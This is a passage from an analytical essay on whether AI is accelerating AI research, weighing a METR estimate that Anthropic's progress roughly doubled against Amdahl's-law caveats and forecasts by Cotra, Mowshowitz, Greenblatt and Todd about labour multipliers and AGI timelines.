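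The multiplier of 10 in this example is real, since the laboratory would have slowed down badly without AI, but it doesn't mean that AGI was arriving ten times sooner. This warning also applies to staff surveys and to any count of how much research AI does, but not in the same way to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which compares the company's actual pace with its earlier pace.

The warning is also in some tension with Sarma and colleagues' own suggestion that planners revise long timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. By Amdahl's law, automating exactly half of the work at most doubles the pace if people do the rest as before, and in the example above it wouldn't raise the pace at all. A safer test would also require evidence that models are improving faster. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies hold the best data on this and recommend sharing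 it with independent evaluators, roughly as Anthropic later did with METR.

### After METR's report

Several forecasters had expected much less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3x, the top of Greenblatt's range, so his forecast isn't quite refuted, but METR's central estimate is far above it.

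The day after the report came out, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted version. She thinks that, taken naively, the report points to much shorter timelines than most researchers outside the companies have projected, including in AI 2027. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

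Part of her reasoning is that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in labour:

1. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving more than twice as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If computing power for experiments matters equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of this, or 4 to 9 times.
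3. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's human staff isn't growing any faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. This brings her to about 10 times, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

The third step uses the same mechanism as Sarma and colleagues' warning, but here it makes AI look more capable. If progress has doubled while discoveries became harder, AI must be contributing more than the doubling suggests. Cotra notes that her figure is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. Like Greenblatt, she means a gain in speed, not in headcount.

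Newman had told Greenblatt that a tenfold gain by January 2027 would convince him that AI was already close to AGI. By Cotra's figure, that gain arrived about two months early. Yet Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. Either the labour gain is less than tenfold, or a company can get a tenfold gain from AI that still isn't close to AGI.

The first seems at least as likely, because the figure depends so heavily on the squaring. If computing power were no constraint, Cotra's second step would give only 2 to 3 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, a doubling needs 3.5 to 6 times the labour. The staff polls are too weak to settle the matter.

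Mowshowitz was less surprised. He changed his mind only slightly because he already expected short timelines, and he argued that anyone who had to make a major update had been making a mistake. He thinks the finding means progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and that on a naive extrapolation AI might be able to improve itself without people in less than a year. He also quotes an extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Sarma and colleagues' warning applies to Todd's figures because they measure how much of the work AI does. Claude could lead most of the research without the pace of research rising in proportion.

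Cotra and Mowshowitz both treat the doubling as evidence of what comes next. Their arguments don't require Anthropic's present models to be AGI, or the economy to have changed already. The Indian Express similarly describes AI that designs its own successor without human help as a key indicator of AGI, and points out that people at Anthropic still control the process.

The experts in the pilot study went further, taking a threefold speed-up to imply AGI. This may be partly because the number was larger. By the arithmetic used earlier, a tripling needs 25 times the labour, while a doubling needs only 9 times. It may also be because their speed-up was hypothetical. A forecaster who has to imagine what could make progress three times as fast will naturally think of AGI, whereas METR could observe assistants in use inside a company.

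The pilot study's question is still open. If Anthropic made two years of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, it would need to make another four by October 2027 to fit six years into two. The last period that counts is 2027 and 2028, and a steady twofold pace would fall short there too, because the average has to be threefold. METR's estimate also covers only one company, uses a capabilities index instead of effective compute, and takes as its baseline a period when progress may have been unusually slow. Even so, the superforecasters' 8% looks low, given that the pace now needs to rise by only 50%.
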